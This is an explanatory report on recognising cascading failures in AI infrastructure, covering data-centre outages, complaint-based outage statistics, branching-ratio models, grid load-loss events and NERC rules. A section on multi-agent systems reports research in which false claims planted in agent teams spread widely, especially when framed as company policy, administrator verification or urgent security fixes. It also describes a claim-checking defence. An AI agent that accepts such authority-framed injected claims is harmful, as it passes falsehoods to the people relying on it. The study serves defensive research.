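# Recognising recurrent failure patterns in AI infrastructure before they cascade

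## What a cascade in AI infrastructure is and what can be seen before it

AI infrastructure is the power, buildings, chips, networks, software, models and agents that deliver AI services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, and the services that depend on them. These parts rely on one another, so a small failure in one can cause others to fail in turn, which engineers call a cascade. To recognise a cascade early enough to stop it, operators and regulators need to know how the parts fit together and what tends to change before they fail.

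### The layers of an AI service

A data centre draws power from the grid, keeps batteries or generators in reserve, and removes the heat its computers produce. Most computers that run AI use GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that suit AI models because they perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Networks connect the GPUs to each other and the data centre to its users.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Inference runs the trained model to answer a request. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business, points out that training needs very high bandwidth between GPUs inside a data centre, while inference needs fast connections to places near the users. An interruption during training wastes the owner's time and money, whereas one during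 inference affects customers within seconds.

Serving software sits between users and the model. It queues requests and spreads them across many servers so that none receives too many, which is called load balancing. Redundancy means having more servers, power feeds or network routes than the work requires, and failover is the switch to a spare when the part in use stops. Agents sit above the model. They are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and operates other software. Other services build on agents. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities already use AI to balance load on the electricity grid, and emergency call centres use it to sort incoming reports. The grid that powers data centres therefore also depends on them in places.

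Users see none of this, only whether the app works. Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, divides the system behind an AI app into four layers. InfoCom's *Η Ookla καταγράφει αύξηση στις διακοπές λειτουργίας των εφαρμογών AI* (2026) lists them as the product itself, the provider's orchestration software, the big cloud companies, and access, which covers identity checks, content delivery networks and DNS (the system that turns website names into network addresses). A failed prompt or a login loop can start in any of them. OpenAI traced errors on 10 June 2025 to an operating-system update on its GPU servers, and a problem on 3 February 2026 to a configuration change in a critical part of the code. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that these layers make AI a deeper single point of failure than the cloud alone, because a business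 that buys an AI service takes on the risks of both the cloud company and the AI provider.

### From a fault to a cascade

Suppose a chain of clinics takes bookings through an AI agent. The agent's model runs on three groups of GPU servers, and each group can answer 100 requests a second. On a busy afternoon, 240 requests arrive every second, and the load balancer sends 80 to each group.

The pump that cools group A has a worn bearing, which has had no visible effects so far. The worn bearing is a fault, meaning a defect or broken part that may or may not have visible effects. At 14:00 the pump seizes. This is the trigger, the event that starts the failure. Group A overheats and shuts down, and the load balancer sends group A's 80 requests to the other two groups. Each now receives 120 requests but can handle only 100. Group B falls behind and stops responding, so group C receives all 240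 requests and stops responding too. The clinics can no longer take bookings. This is an incident, an event in which a service fails, degrades or causes harm. It is also a cascade, because A's failure overloaded B, and B's failure then caused C to fail.

If the same afternoon had brought 180 requests a second, group A would have failed exactly as before, but B and C would have taken 90 each and no patient would have noticed. That would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm or an outage but did not. The bearing and the pump are the same in both cases. The difference is spare capacity, which is one of the conditions that determine how far a failure spreads, whatever the trigger.

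Suppose instead that the pump works but all three groups have the same defective driver (the software through which a computer controls its chips), and at midnight the defect stops every group. This is a common-cause failure because the groups failed together from a shared defect, without one failure causing the next. A fourth group would have kept the clinics' service running through the pump failure, with 80 requests going to each remaining group, but a fourth group with the same driver would also have stopped at midnight.

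Operators can often use logs to tell the two cases apart. In the cascade, the load on B rises before B fails, whereas in the common-cause failure all three groups stop with no rise in load beforehand. Real events can be harder to classify. If an operator installs a bad update on one group after another, the groups fail in sequence, as they would in a cascade, even though the failures share a cause. A shared defect that stops two groups can also overload the third.

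Real outages have the same elements. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes an underground cable fault in October that cut the main electricity supply to one of Google's three London data-centre zones and disrupted its services for about six hours. In its report, Google also blamed misconfigured logic in an industrial controller, which failed to check both for low voltage and for the position of a circuit breaker. The misconfiguration had presumably been there for some time without doing harm until the cable fault triggered the outage.

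Services can also fail close together by chance. In one week of November 2026, Microsoft's email, the US air traffic system, Chase bank and several Apple services all went down. *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026) reports two explanations. Mark Giles, Ookla's research director, thought it looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Senator Mark Warner suspected that the outages all came from organisations rushing to install security patches because AI tools now find software flaws faster than companies can fix them.

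Giles also gave a base rate that allows a rough check. Slightly more than once a week on average, a single company draws more than 50,000 US complaints in a day. If such outages were independent and averaged, say, 1.1 a week, the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of independent events) would predict four or more in about 2.6% of weeks, or roughly one week a year. Downdetector counted four in that November week and more than four in two other weeks of the past year, one of them Christmas week. That is slightly more clustering than chance predicts, but far too little to establish a shared cause. It does not refute Warner either. According to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*, Giles himself stressed that the site's data cannot settle the matter.

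It is similarly unclear why ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all suffered outages at once on 3 September 2026. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the event as a harm because users lost access, and notes that the companies confirmed the disruptions. That record is consistent with the failure of a shared supplier, with users overloading each chatbot in turn as they left one that had failed, or with coincidence.

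### Three kinds of warning

The easiest warning to act on is the return of a known pattern. This can't help the first time a failure happens, because somebody must have already recorded what the measurements looked like in the run-up and be watching for the same thing. A good candidate is the February 2026 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites. According to Haranas, a cleanup job took an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses on a list, and it withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers reversed the change. A machine can now check for a job that is about to delete far more than it normally does, and Cloudflare promised better monitoring for unusually widespread changes. In its general account of how it handles risky changes, Cloudflare says it has identified its high-risk configuration systems and now releases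 changes to them gradually, with health checks running, so that its teams can undo a bad change before it reaches customers' traffic.

A shrinking safety margin can give warning with no earlier failure to learn from. What it requires is a known limit and a measurement of the distance to it. In the clinic example, let *N* be the number of server groups, *c* the capacity of each and *D* the demand. The service survives the loss of one group if *D* is no greater than (*N* − 1) × *c*, so the margin is

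*M* = (*N* − 1) × *c* − *D*

With three groups of 100, losing one leaves 200, so the margin is 20 when demand is 180 and −40 when demand is 240. All three groups work normally at both levels, so checking only whether each server is up would show no difference. The method depends on accurate inputs. In Google's London zone, the logic of the controller that managed power was wrong. An engineer who counts a backup that will not start, or treats three groups as independent when they share a driver, will overestimate the margin.

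Sometimes a measurement departs from normal before anyone can explain why. To notice this, an operator needs a record of what is normal for each hour and day of the week, and a rule for how large a departure deserves attention. Cloudflare looks for internet outages this way, by tracking traffic volume from a country or network over time. It draws on several sources, including DNS lookups, web requests and error logs, and uses more than one signal to be more confident that an anomaly is real. This is the only one of the three kinds that could catch a wholly new failure, but it doesn't give the engineer on duty a diagnosis or a remedy, and some failures barely change the measurements. An HSToday opinion piece describes a form of silent degradation in which AI systems drift away from what their operators expect without crossing any threshold, but it offers no measured cases.

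How useful these warnings are depends on their lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. If a temperature alarm sounds in group A's room at 14:02 and bookings stop at 14:10, the lead time is eight minutes. If moving the traffic to another data centre takes twenty minutes, the alarm was correct but came too late. Tracking the margin between demand and the limit could have given a much earlier warning. If demand grows by 5 requests a second each week, it takes four weeks to rise from 180 requests a second to the limit of 200.

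Customers of an AI service often get no advance warning of an incident. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) puts the impact of an incident on 18 June between 06:55 and 07:40 UTC. The earliest entry on that page is timestamped 07:41, so a business that relied on it for warning would have learned of the incident 46 minutes after the impact began and one minute after it ended.

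### Counting disruptions by counting complaints

Gioino notes that no US agency publishes a running count of outages and that companies disclose their own one at a time, if at all. The nearest thing to a public record is Downdetector. Estado de Minas' *Como o Downdetector se tornou o 'oráculo' da internet mundial* (2026) explains that the site gathers complaints from its own pages and social media, works out how many are normal for each service at a given time of day, and flags a possible outage when the number rises far above that. Complaints are its only signal, and it does not identify the type of failure behind them.

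Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms, made between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counts a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service receives more than ten times its median daily number of complaints for the whole period. For the four AI apps together, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth, and then to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Each app is counted separately, so two apps failing on the same day count as two disruption days. The 51 days are about 14% of the 360 service-days in that quarter (four apps over 90 days).

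Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 major disruptions, a count that depends on how Ookla defines one. Ookla's threshold stays fixed, but complaints rise with the number of users even if a service becomes no less reliable. Claude drew almost no complaints until mid-July 2025, which leaves roughly 195 of the 471 days close to zero. Its median for the whole period must therefore fall among the quieter days after that, perhaps near 285 complaints, which InfoCom gives as the median day for July 2025. That would put the threshold, at ten times the median, near 2,850. Claude's median day in March 2026 brought 2,830 complaints, so if the estimate is about right, an ordinary day that month fell 20 complaints short of counting as a major disruption.

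The threshold is much higher for ChatGPT. Even at its April 2026 median of 1,166 complaints a day, ChatGPT would need more than 11,660 in a day to exceed it. It had only two such days in the quarter, although it had four of the five largest daily totals of any AI app in the whole period.

Growth probably does not explain everything. Without Claude, 12 disruption days remain, at least double the previous year's count of at most 6, though these numbers are very small. Claude's worst day, 15 April 2026, brought 46,676 complaints, about 16 times its March median, so it would stand out against any reasonable baseline. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla found the disruptions clustered around surges in demand, new model releases and platform instability. The increase is also unusual, because Giles told Gioino that outages across all the services Downdetector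 tracks in the US and UK have become rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. The jump from 6 to 51 is decent evidence that AI services disappointed many more people in early 2026 than a year before, but it is close to useless as a measure of how much less reliable they became. A median over, say, the previous 28 days would have been a better baseline.

Even with a better baseline, complaint counts don't measure availability, which is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service works. Complaints can understate a failure. Anthropic's 45-minute disruption in June began just before three in the morning in New York, when few Americans were awake to complain. Complaints can also rise for services that haven't failed. While Microsoft's email was down in November 2026, complaints about Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe, in *Microsoft Outage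 Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, thinks this was probably because messages to Outlook users bounced and the senders blamed their own provider. When the social network X failed for about an hour, Tom's Guide's *X was down* recorded a rise in complaints about Amazon's cloud and Cloudflare, both of which reported normal operation. Anyone relying on the complaint curves alone would have seen a cascade or a common cause in each case, when only one service had failed and users were guessing which one.

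Monitoring firms avoid the guesswork by testing services themselves, measuring reachability directly from their own probe locations. ThousandEyes' *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026) uses the firm's monitoring to date the start of a degradation in Claude to around 14:20 UTC on 23 June 2026.

Any monitor needs infrastructure of its own. On 18 November 2025 a failure in Cloudflare's network disrupted services across the web, including Downdetector. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) preserves Ookla's notice attributing the disruption to Cloudflare and gives its length as about 22 hours.

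## Mapping dependencies and estimating how far a failure would spread

A dependency map is a diagram or database of everything a service needs, with a link wherever the failure of one part could affect another. An operator can use it to work out in advance which services a failure would reach, and to check whether a main system and its backup are separate.

### Building the map

The nodes of the map should be things that can fail separately. For the clinics' booking service, they include the agent, the model, the load balancer, the three groups of GPU servers, their driver, the cooling pumps, the power feeds and the companies that supply all of these. Most links show that one part needs another, as group A needs its pump and all three groups need the driver. Other links show that parts share load. Group B doesn't need group A, but it takes over part of A's traffic when A stops, so a map of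 needs alone would miss the cascade that followed the pump failure. It also helps to note on each link how long the dependent part can run without the part it needs (a battery may last a few minutes) and whether a spare takes over automatically.

Engineers find many dependencies by tracing requests. Software attaches an identifier to each request, every component that handles the request logs the identifier and the time, and the joined logs show the request's whole path. Traces omit anything that requests haven't touched, such as a backup provider that has carried no traffic this year or the controller that switches the building to its generators. Customers can fill some of these gaps by writing contracts that require suppliers to name the companies they rely on, though the answers are likely to be less complete further down the supply chain.

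Past outages can reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down. According to Haranas, Microsoft's November 2026 outage affected organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic. It mainly disrupted email, meetings and shared documents. A dependency map for a chatbot could easily omit these services, even though engineers may need them to coordinate a repair. Haranas also cites a ThousandEyes finding that the February 2026 Cloudflare outage was hard to diagnose because the affected companies might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source.

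With a map, a team can check a backup mechanically by listing everything the main system needs, directly or indirectly, and then doing the same for the backup. Anything on both lists can stop both systems. Suppose the clinics sign up a second AI provider, and each provider is down 1% of the time because of its own faults. If those faults are independent, both providers will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also rent their servers from the same cloud company, which is down 0.2% of the time, the clinics will have neither provider for about 0.21% of the time, or 18 hours a year. Adding a third provider on the same cloud would reduce that by less than an hour.

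### The branching ratio

A map shows where a failure could go, but most failures stop well short of that. The simplest estimate of how far they typically get uses the branching ratio, *b*, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes *b* others on average, each of those causes *b* more, and so on. If *b* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

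1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

The table adds two columns that need one more assumption, namely that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution.

| *b* | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 87 |

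At *b* = 0.9, four in ten initial failures spread no further, and the average total reaches ten only because a few cascades are very large. A dozen small incidents are therefore little evidence that the next one will be small. The estimate is also very sensitive to *b* when *b* is close to 1. If *b* could be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected total could be anywhere from 7 to 20. When *b* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and one failure may keep spreading until few parts are left to fail.

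To estimate *b*, an analyst sorts past failures into generations. The initial failures form the first generation, the ones they caused form the second, and so on. The standard method, the Harris estimator, divides the number of failures caused by earlier failures by the number that could have caused later ones. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010) adapted it in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure* to cascades that stop because they run out of components. Their model uses *b* and the average number of initial failures to predict the distribution of cascade sizes.

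The model assumes that each failure causes others independently, that *b* stays the same throughout a cascade and from one day to the next, and that plenty of working parts always remain. The second assumption fails for the clinics because the loss of group A spreads at 240 requests a second but not at 180, so a value of *b* averaged over the two afternoons would be wrong for both. The model also cannot represent a shared defect. If a faulty driver stops three groups at midnight, the analyst must either count three initial failures or invent a chain between them.

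### Fourteen years of power-line outages

Much of the work on estimating *b* from real failures comes from electricity networks, where utilities have kept consistent outage records for decades. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applied a branching model to nine years of outages on a system of about 200 lines. *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data* (Dobson, 2012) used such records to predict the total number of outages that would follow from a given number of initial ones.

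*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) uses a larger set of records, 44,593 outages that a North American utility logged over 14 years. An earlier attempt to place such outages on an existing network model had trouble because the two databases named and divided the equipment differently. Dobson and colleagues therefore built the map from the outages themselves, connecting two substations whenever the log contained an outage of a line between them. This gave them 614 lines between 361 points. The map leaves out lines that never failed, but every outage in the log can be located on it.

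They grouped the 10,942 automatic outages, those that happened without an operator's decision, into cascades using only the time between outages. A gap of an hour or more started a new cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute started a new generation. This produced 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation.

These counts give bounds on *b*. Each cascade has at least one initial outage, so at most 4,255 outages followed from earlier ones. The cascades contain 2,426 later generations, each with at least one outage, so at least 2,426 outages followed from others. Dividing these limits by the total of 10,942 outages puts *b* between 0.22 and 0.39, which means an average of about 1.3 to 1.6 outages per initial outage, counting the initial one.

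That average doesn't show how much the chance of further spread rises during a cascade. Only 16% of first generations led to a second, but 55% of later generations led to another. Part of the rise is because later generations contain more outages. But they average at most 1.75 outages, which could raise the 16% to no more than about 29% if every outage were equally likely to spread. A cascade that had already spread once was therefore much more likely to spread again than a constant *b* would predict, so the second generation is a good point to raise an alarm. Some of the effect may be due to storms, which can take out several lines in a row without one outage causing the next. A method that uses only the time between outages can't distinguish storm damage from outages that cause others.

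The outages also tended to spread beyond neighbouring lines. In 23% of steps from one generation to the next, the same line failed again, and in 17% a neighbouring line failed. The other 60% went further, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles of line. A map of the physical network would therefore have been a poor guide to what failed next. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, a 2015 paper on which Dobson also worked, instead uses a graph of which outages tend to follow which. An AI operator could build a similar graph from its incident logs. In that graph, two server groups in different cities may be close neighbours because one load balancer serves both.

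The estimate also depends on which kinds of failure the analyst counts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks line outages together with lost customer load and isolated parts of the network, and finds more propagation than a model that tracks only one of these. Similarly, an AI operator who counts crashed servers but ignores timeouts and failed logins will probably underestimate *b*.

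### Data centres that leave the grid together

A dependency map needs links in both directions between data centres and the grid, because the grid's stability increasingly depends on data centres continuing to draw power. Supply must match demand from moment to moment, so when a very large consumer suddenly disconnects, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

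The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, investigated one such event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states, says the event occurred in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centres. Automatic controls tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, so the grid had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protective equipment cleared each one correctly, the longest in 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

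About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid because the data centres' own controls, not the utility, switched them to backup power. NERC traced most of the loss to a rule that some of these controls follow. Typically, after three voltage dips within a minute, a site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

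Under that typical rule, the outcome depended on the timing of the reconnection attempts. If the line's controls had waited another 45 seconds before the second round and kept the later intervals the same, no minute would have contained three dips, although only by a fraction of a second. Each party knew its own settings, but recognising the danger required both the utility's reconnection schedule and the data centres' counting rule.

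The event was a near miss by the standards of this field. Frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered the voltage by switching out equipment that supports it. The event was also a common-cause failure, since many sites reacted the same way to the same dips. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames copied designs. He argues that each site's settings were sensible for that site, but that the industry repeated them from campus to campus and nobody coordinated them with the grid. He wants data centres to abandon the counting rule and utilities to publish their reconnection schedules.

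On 22 July 2026 a much larger event began with a single fault on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid at once, and the resulting high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave. The first wave was again a common-cause failure, but it triggered the second, which makes the event a cascade. Every 100 megawatts lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 37 more. That ratio comes from one event and counts megawatts, whereas *b* counts failures, so it can't predict the next event. The event does show that one group of data centres can now push another off the grid. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, less than the sum of the two waves, perhaps because some sites had returned before others left. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

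### What NERC found and required

Since the 2024 event, NERC has been trying to get planners the information they were missing. It sent grid companies an alert in September 2025 and found from their replies that most lacked adequate procedures for these loads. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 megawatts of data-centre load, and that planners' models could not predict how 77% of it (25,504 megawatts) would behave in a disturbance. In January, NERC (2026) announced a review of crypto-mining sites that had reduced their demand during voltage dips in much the same way.

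NERC issued its strongest alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on 4 May 2026. It lists seven actions for grid companies. Planners should collect each site's backup-power settings, including the voltage and delay at which the site reconnects, and look for single faults that could take many sites off the grid at once. They should review a site again if its use changes, for instance from crypto mining to AI training. Other actions cover tests before a site opens, protection settings, fault recorders and direct communication between grid operators and data centres. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they could decline to carry out the actions without penalty.

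Without a site's real settings, planners must guess. Savalia says Texas planners assume that a doubtful site will disconnect if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't return. All six dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that, so this rule would have predicted that the load would disconnect at the first dip, but most of it stayed connected until the third. The assumption is suitably cautious about the size of the loss, but planners could not have learned from it that a longer wait between reconnection attempts could prevent the loss.

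On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory reliability standards by 31 December (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts with a connection of 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the Commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

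Two gaps remain. PJM says that the first standards will not specify which voltage and frequency disturbances a data centre must stay connected through, and expects those requirements in 2027. Texas's version of those requirements took effect on 1 August 2026. The size threshold also applies to each site separately, although the danger comes from many sites disconnecting at once. Thirty 40-megawatt sites with the same counting rule could remove 1,200 megawatts at once, and none would reach the 50-megawatt threshold. NERC's May alert mentioned a lower draft threshold of 20 megawatts for deciding which operators to register.

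### Errors that agents pass to each other

When AI agents work as a team, a failure often spreads as a false statement. One agent makes a mistake, another treats it as fact and builds on it, and every server involved keeps running normally.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the ways such teams go wrong. Human experts studied 150 traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did, and agreed closely on how to label them. The researchers then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks (software for building such teams). Their taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems in the system's design, such as an agent that doesn't know when to stop; problems between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it; and poor checking of the result. Operators can use these categories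 to label incidents and notice repeats. The taxonomy doesn't measure how far an error travels, so it can't supply a value for *b*.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far one false statement spread through teams of agents. They planted the statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions. They counted another agent as infected if its output repeated the statement or relied on it, but not if the agent rejected it. They tested six frameworks with three layouts: a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next; a star, where a central supervisor exchanges messages with workers; and a mesh, where agents share their messages widely. In five of the six frameworks, every agent became infected, even in some teams with a dedicated reviewer.

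In two star frameworks, an error spread much further when it started with the supervisor than when it started with a worker. In LangGraph, an error from the supervisor infected the whole team, while one from a worker infected only 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Later corrections also had to undo more contaminated work, with an average of 3.9 rounds at the sixth step compared with 1.0 at the second.

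The near-total infection in the first experiment probably overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. In LangChain, a chain framework, a false claim with no special framing reached the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. Claims presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator did so in 85% to 97% of runs, and those presented as an urgent security fix did so every time. CrewAI was more resistant, with success rates of 32% to 52% for the two kinds of framing. Anyone monitoring a team of agents should therefore pay special attention to claims that appeal to authority.

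They also propose an early warning that resembles the branching ratio. Let *β* be the chance that an infected agent passes the error to a given neighbour in one round, and *δ* the chance that an infected agent drops it. The shape of the network enters through *ρ*, the spectral radius of its table of links, which is *n* − 1 if all *n* agents read each other's messages. A small error should grow at first if

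*R* = *βρ*/*δ* is greater than 1

The fitted values for the mesh layout were *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. With three agents that all read each other, *ρ* is 2 and *R* is about 30. An alarm set at *R* = 1 would therefore always be on, because agents rarely drop an error once they have adopted it. In the star layout the fitted *δ* was zero, which leaves *R* undefined, and the paper warns against relying on the ratio in such cases. *R* can also be zero when errors spread, because a strictly one-way chain has a *ρ* of zero even though an error at the start can pass through every agent. *R* may help to compare two designs of the same team, but it looks weak as an early-warning indicator.

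Their defence, a program that sits between the agents, is more promising. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back for correction and, depending on its settings, either checks unfamiliar claims or labels them and passes them on. The researchers report that this kept the error from affecting the final result in at least 89% of runs. The program also maps which claims depend on which, and it can reconstruct such a map from old logs. After an incident, an engineer could use the map to find the agent that introduced an error and everything that later relied on it.

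### Supplier concentration in finance

Financial regulators face the same problem across thousands of firms. If many banks rely on one AI supplier, its failure could disrupt them all at once. Banks that rely on similar models might also all sell the same assets at the same time, even if no system has failed.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in the major economies, discusses both risks in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The indicators it discusses for supplier dependence cover how critical an AI service is to the firms that use it, how concentrated its suppliers are, and how easily a firm could replace one. For correlated behaviour, the Board looks at how widely firms rely on common models and data. It acknowledges that authorities are at an early stage and lack comparable data,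 partly because definitions of AI differ between firms and countries.

A concentration figure also depends heavily on which layer an authority measures. A standard measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 if a single supplier has the whole market. Suppose five AI vendors each serve a fifth of the banks. The index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so the risk looks fairly well spread. But if four of the vendors run on the same cloud and the fifth uses another, the index for cloud companies is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A regulator that asked the banks only for the names of their AI vendors could calculate only the first figure. It would need the vendors' contracts to calculate the second, and it may have no power to demand them.

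Correlated behaviour is harder to detect in advance, because firms whose models agree may behave differently until an unusual event gives them all the same reason to act. Similarly, the July 2024 data centres shared a rule that had no visible effect until the third voltage dip.

### The chatbot outages of 3 September 2026

The companies' accounts of that day add detail but don't show whether the failures were connected. Walker noted at the time, in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), that it was unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to be down at once. The table combines the companies' statements and status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

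| Service | Reported times (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | From 13:30, for up to about three and a half hours | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 to 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |
| Cursor, a coding tool | Same period | The problems at Grok and Claude |

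The reported start times are slightly inconsistent. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although the times it gives put Claude's errors seven minutes earlier. IBTimes Australia dates the ChatGPT outage from 14:58. A status page may show when a company first noticed a problem, posted a notice or later decided the problem had begun, so a few minutes' difference can't establish which service failed first.

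Gemini does not belong on the list of confirmed outages, although the OECD's incident entry includes it. Users complained about it, but Google never confirmed a general failure. IBTimes Australia found only a notice about newly created access keys in one of Google's developer tools.

The only confirmed link is Cursor's, since the company blamed its troubles on Grok and Claude. There may be another. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, so other companies were using that site. If Claude had been running partly in Memphis, one failure could explain both the Grok and Claude outages and their almost identical start times. But Anthropic's spokesperson named no outside provider, and Xinhua reports that public information has not confirmed a common cause.

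ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour later, which fits a shared failure less well. OpenAI attributed them to a routing error, which doesn't support the idea that users leaving the other two services overloaded ChatGPT.

Some press reports went much further than the evidence. The Greek site insider.gr stated as fact that the problem lay in the foundations of the internet, and suggested the big cloud companies, international traffic routes or DNS as possible causes. Its main evidence was that Downdetector complaints had risen for all the services in the same minute. But the companies running those services gave start times up to 80 minutes apart, and people also report problems with services that are working. According to CircleID, the public status pages of Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and Cloudflare showed no major incident at the time. That makes a large cloud failure less likely,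 though a status page can miss a smaller fault in a shared supplier.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for simultaneous outages than it may seem. Suppose each of three services independently has λ incidents a year, with an average length of *d* years. All three will be down together about 3λ³*d*² times a year. If each has 50 two-hour incidents a year, that is about once every 51 years. But if incidents happen only during the same quarter of the week, for instance because companies release changes and users are busiest in American working hours, it is about once every three years. Doubling each service's number of incidents makes a triple overlap eight times as frequent.

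These rates are only illustrative, and even better ones would not establish what happened on 3 September. To do that, an investigator would need to know which companies were using the Memphis site and when each company's servers there began to fail. SpaceXAI should have both pieces of information. If Anthropic was using the site and its servers there stopped when Grok's did, those two outages almost certainly had the same cause. ChatGPT's outage would still need a separate explanation.

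## Choosing signals, from failing chips to wrong answers

A dependency map shows where a failure could spread, but operators still have to notice that one has begun. How quickly they notice depends heavily on the layer. An automatic check can spot a dead GPU in seconds, whereas a model that has started to give worse answers may go unnoticed for weeks while every server looks healthy. Operators therefore need different signals at each layer, from memory errors at the bottom to customer complaints at the top.

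### Failing hardware

In each step of a large training job, every GPU processes its share of the examples, and then the GPUs combine their results. None can start the next step until that exchange is complete, so a single failed machine can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, measured failures over 11 months on two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. On the larger cluster they counted 6.5 failures per thousand server-days. If a job uses *N* servers and each fails *r* times a day, the average time before the job meets a failure is

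1/(*N* × *r*) days

A job on 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, should have a failure every 1.8 hours. A job eight times larger should have one about every 14 minutes. Both figures are projections, because the largest jobs in the data used about 4,000 GPUs.

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that memory errors were the most common fault at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, making up 38.9% of those logged over seven months. Most server memory carries an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that typically let the hardware repair one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two. GPUs can also swap a failing row of memory for a spare one. A rising count of repaired errors or used-up spares might therefore be a sign of trouble, and an error that the hardware can't repair is a reason to act at once. Meta's scheduler responds to one by immediately taking the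 server out of use and restarting its jobs elsewhere.

But gradual signs like these seem to be rare. Deng and colleagues report that they hardly ever saw a machine deteriorate before a fault. When a fault is sudden, operators have only until the whole job stops to respond. The healthy machines wait for the missing one until a timer runs out, which takes ten minutes to an hour depending on the software. The job usually makes no progress during that wait, so quick detection reduces idle GPU time but doesn't prevent the interruption.

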